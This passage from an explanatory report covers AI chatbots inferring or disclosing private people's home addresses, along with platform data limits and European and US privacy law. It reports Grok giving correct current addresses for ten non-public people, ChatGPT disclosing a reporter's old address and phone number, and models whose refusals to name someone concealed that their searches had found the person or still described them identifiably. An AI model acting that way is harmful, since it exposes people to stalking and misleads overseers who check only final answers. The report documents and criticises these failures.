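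Chatbots have responded just as unevenly to direct requests for an address. In late 2025, the technology news site Futurism asked Grok, X's chatbot, for people's addresses by name. Grok flatly declined only once, whereas ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined. According to Business Today (2025), Futurism tried 33 names of people who were not public figures, and Grok gave correct, current home addresses for ten and out-of-date ones for seven. OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the disclosures as actual harm rather than a risk.

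This small test is rare evidence on the third view's second step, getting from a name to an address. Grok's 10 out of 33, about 30%, is far below LPAuditor's 92%, but Grok started with a name and needed no geotags. According to EPIC, a US privacy organisation, the addresses apparently came from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal details. If so, turning off geotags or rewriting posts would not have protected these people.

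EPIC also asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide someone's home address, and all four refused, at least at first. The question named nobody, which made it easy to refuse. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT did disclose a reporter's address and phone number, though both were old.

A refusal can also hide how much a model has found. When Wen and Li instructed models not to identify anyone, average accuracy fell from 75% to 22%, and two of the 12 combinations never gave a correct name. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it. In 58%, the answer still described the person, sometimes in enough detail to identify them. A company that checks only whether the final answer names someone would miss both problems.

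Apart from the 2023 test, these figures concern names. They don't show how often current models refuse when someone gives them a stranger's posts and asks where the writer lives. That request is harder to judge, because people also have harmless reasons to ask where a photo was taken or where a dialect comes from.

### What platforms limit

Platforms can make posts harder to collect in bulk. When Drakonakis and colleagues did their study, Twitter's free service for programmers returned only a user's 3,200 most recent tweets. As people kept tweeting, their old coordinates became unavailable through that service, and sooner for those who tweeted most. The limit didn't apply to customers who paid for the full archive. In 2023, Twitter ended most free access for outside software, and Reddit began charging for heavy use.

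Such limits make it harder to search thousands of accounts. They do much less to stop a determined stalker, who can read or copy one person's public page by hand. They also make it harder for independent researchers to measure the risk.

Platforms' own AI features don't depend on outside access. Chen and colleagues reviewed the policies of ten large platforms with such features and found that half explicitly use people's published posts as material for language models. They also describe AI search tools that kept showing personal details, including phone numbers, after the original posts were gone. When they reported the problems, some platforms didn't reply and only one indicated that it planned to act.

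Platforms could also remove hidden location data from every photo on upload, as Chen and colleagues recommend. Of 49 images their agent collected from the web, seven still had their original metadata, which in some cases included a location. Removing the data would be one of the few protections that, like Twitter's 2015 change, require nothing of users.

### What the law covers

European law protects an inferred address in much the same way as a recorded one. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and the definition mentions location data. The law also covers public posts. A company that works out Dessa's address from her posts therefore needs a legal basis, such as her consent or a legitimate interest that her rights don't override, and it usually has to inform her. Stricter rules can apply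 if the inference reveals something about her health. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that these rules also cover information that reveals sensitive facts indirectly.

The GDPR treats people who post under a pseudonym as identifiable if someone could name them by means "reasonably likely to be used". As agents make identification easier, more pseudonymous accounts could meet that test.

The EU's ePrivacy Directive gives extra protection to location collected from a device. An app or website generally needs consent before it reads information from a person's phone, including the phone's coordinates. The rule doesn't cover a guess that somebody makes from words Dessa has already published.

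The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activities, so a man who looks for Dessa's address for his own purposes may not be subject to the regulation, though the company whose chatbot he uses is. Laws against stalking and harassment can still apply to what he does with the address.

In practice, people have to find out what is exposed before they can use their rights. Chen and colleagues showed volunteers what their agent had found and helped some of them ask websites to erase it. The websites removed the original pages and later copies, but all the volunteers still felt the information was beyond their control.

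The United States relies on state laws and narrower federal rules, which often distinguish between device data and inferences. California's privacy law, the source of the 564-metre limit in the photo tests, gives special protection to "precise geolocation", but defines it as data derived from a device. An address that a model infers from remarks about trams and ferries would probably not qualify, even if it were correct.

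California's law also excludes much of what people make public themselves. But the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that an inference counts as personal information if a business uses it to build a profile of someone, even if it was drawn from public sources. Dessa could therefore ask a company covered by the law what it has inferred about her. The law applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, so it gives her no such right against a private individual.

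The best-known US ruling on location privacy also concerns devices. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's past location records from a phone company. The Court called its decision narrow and did not consider what police may infer from public posts.
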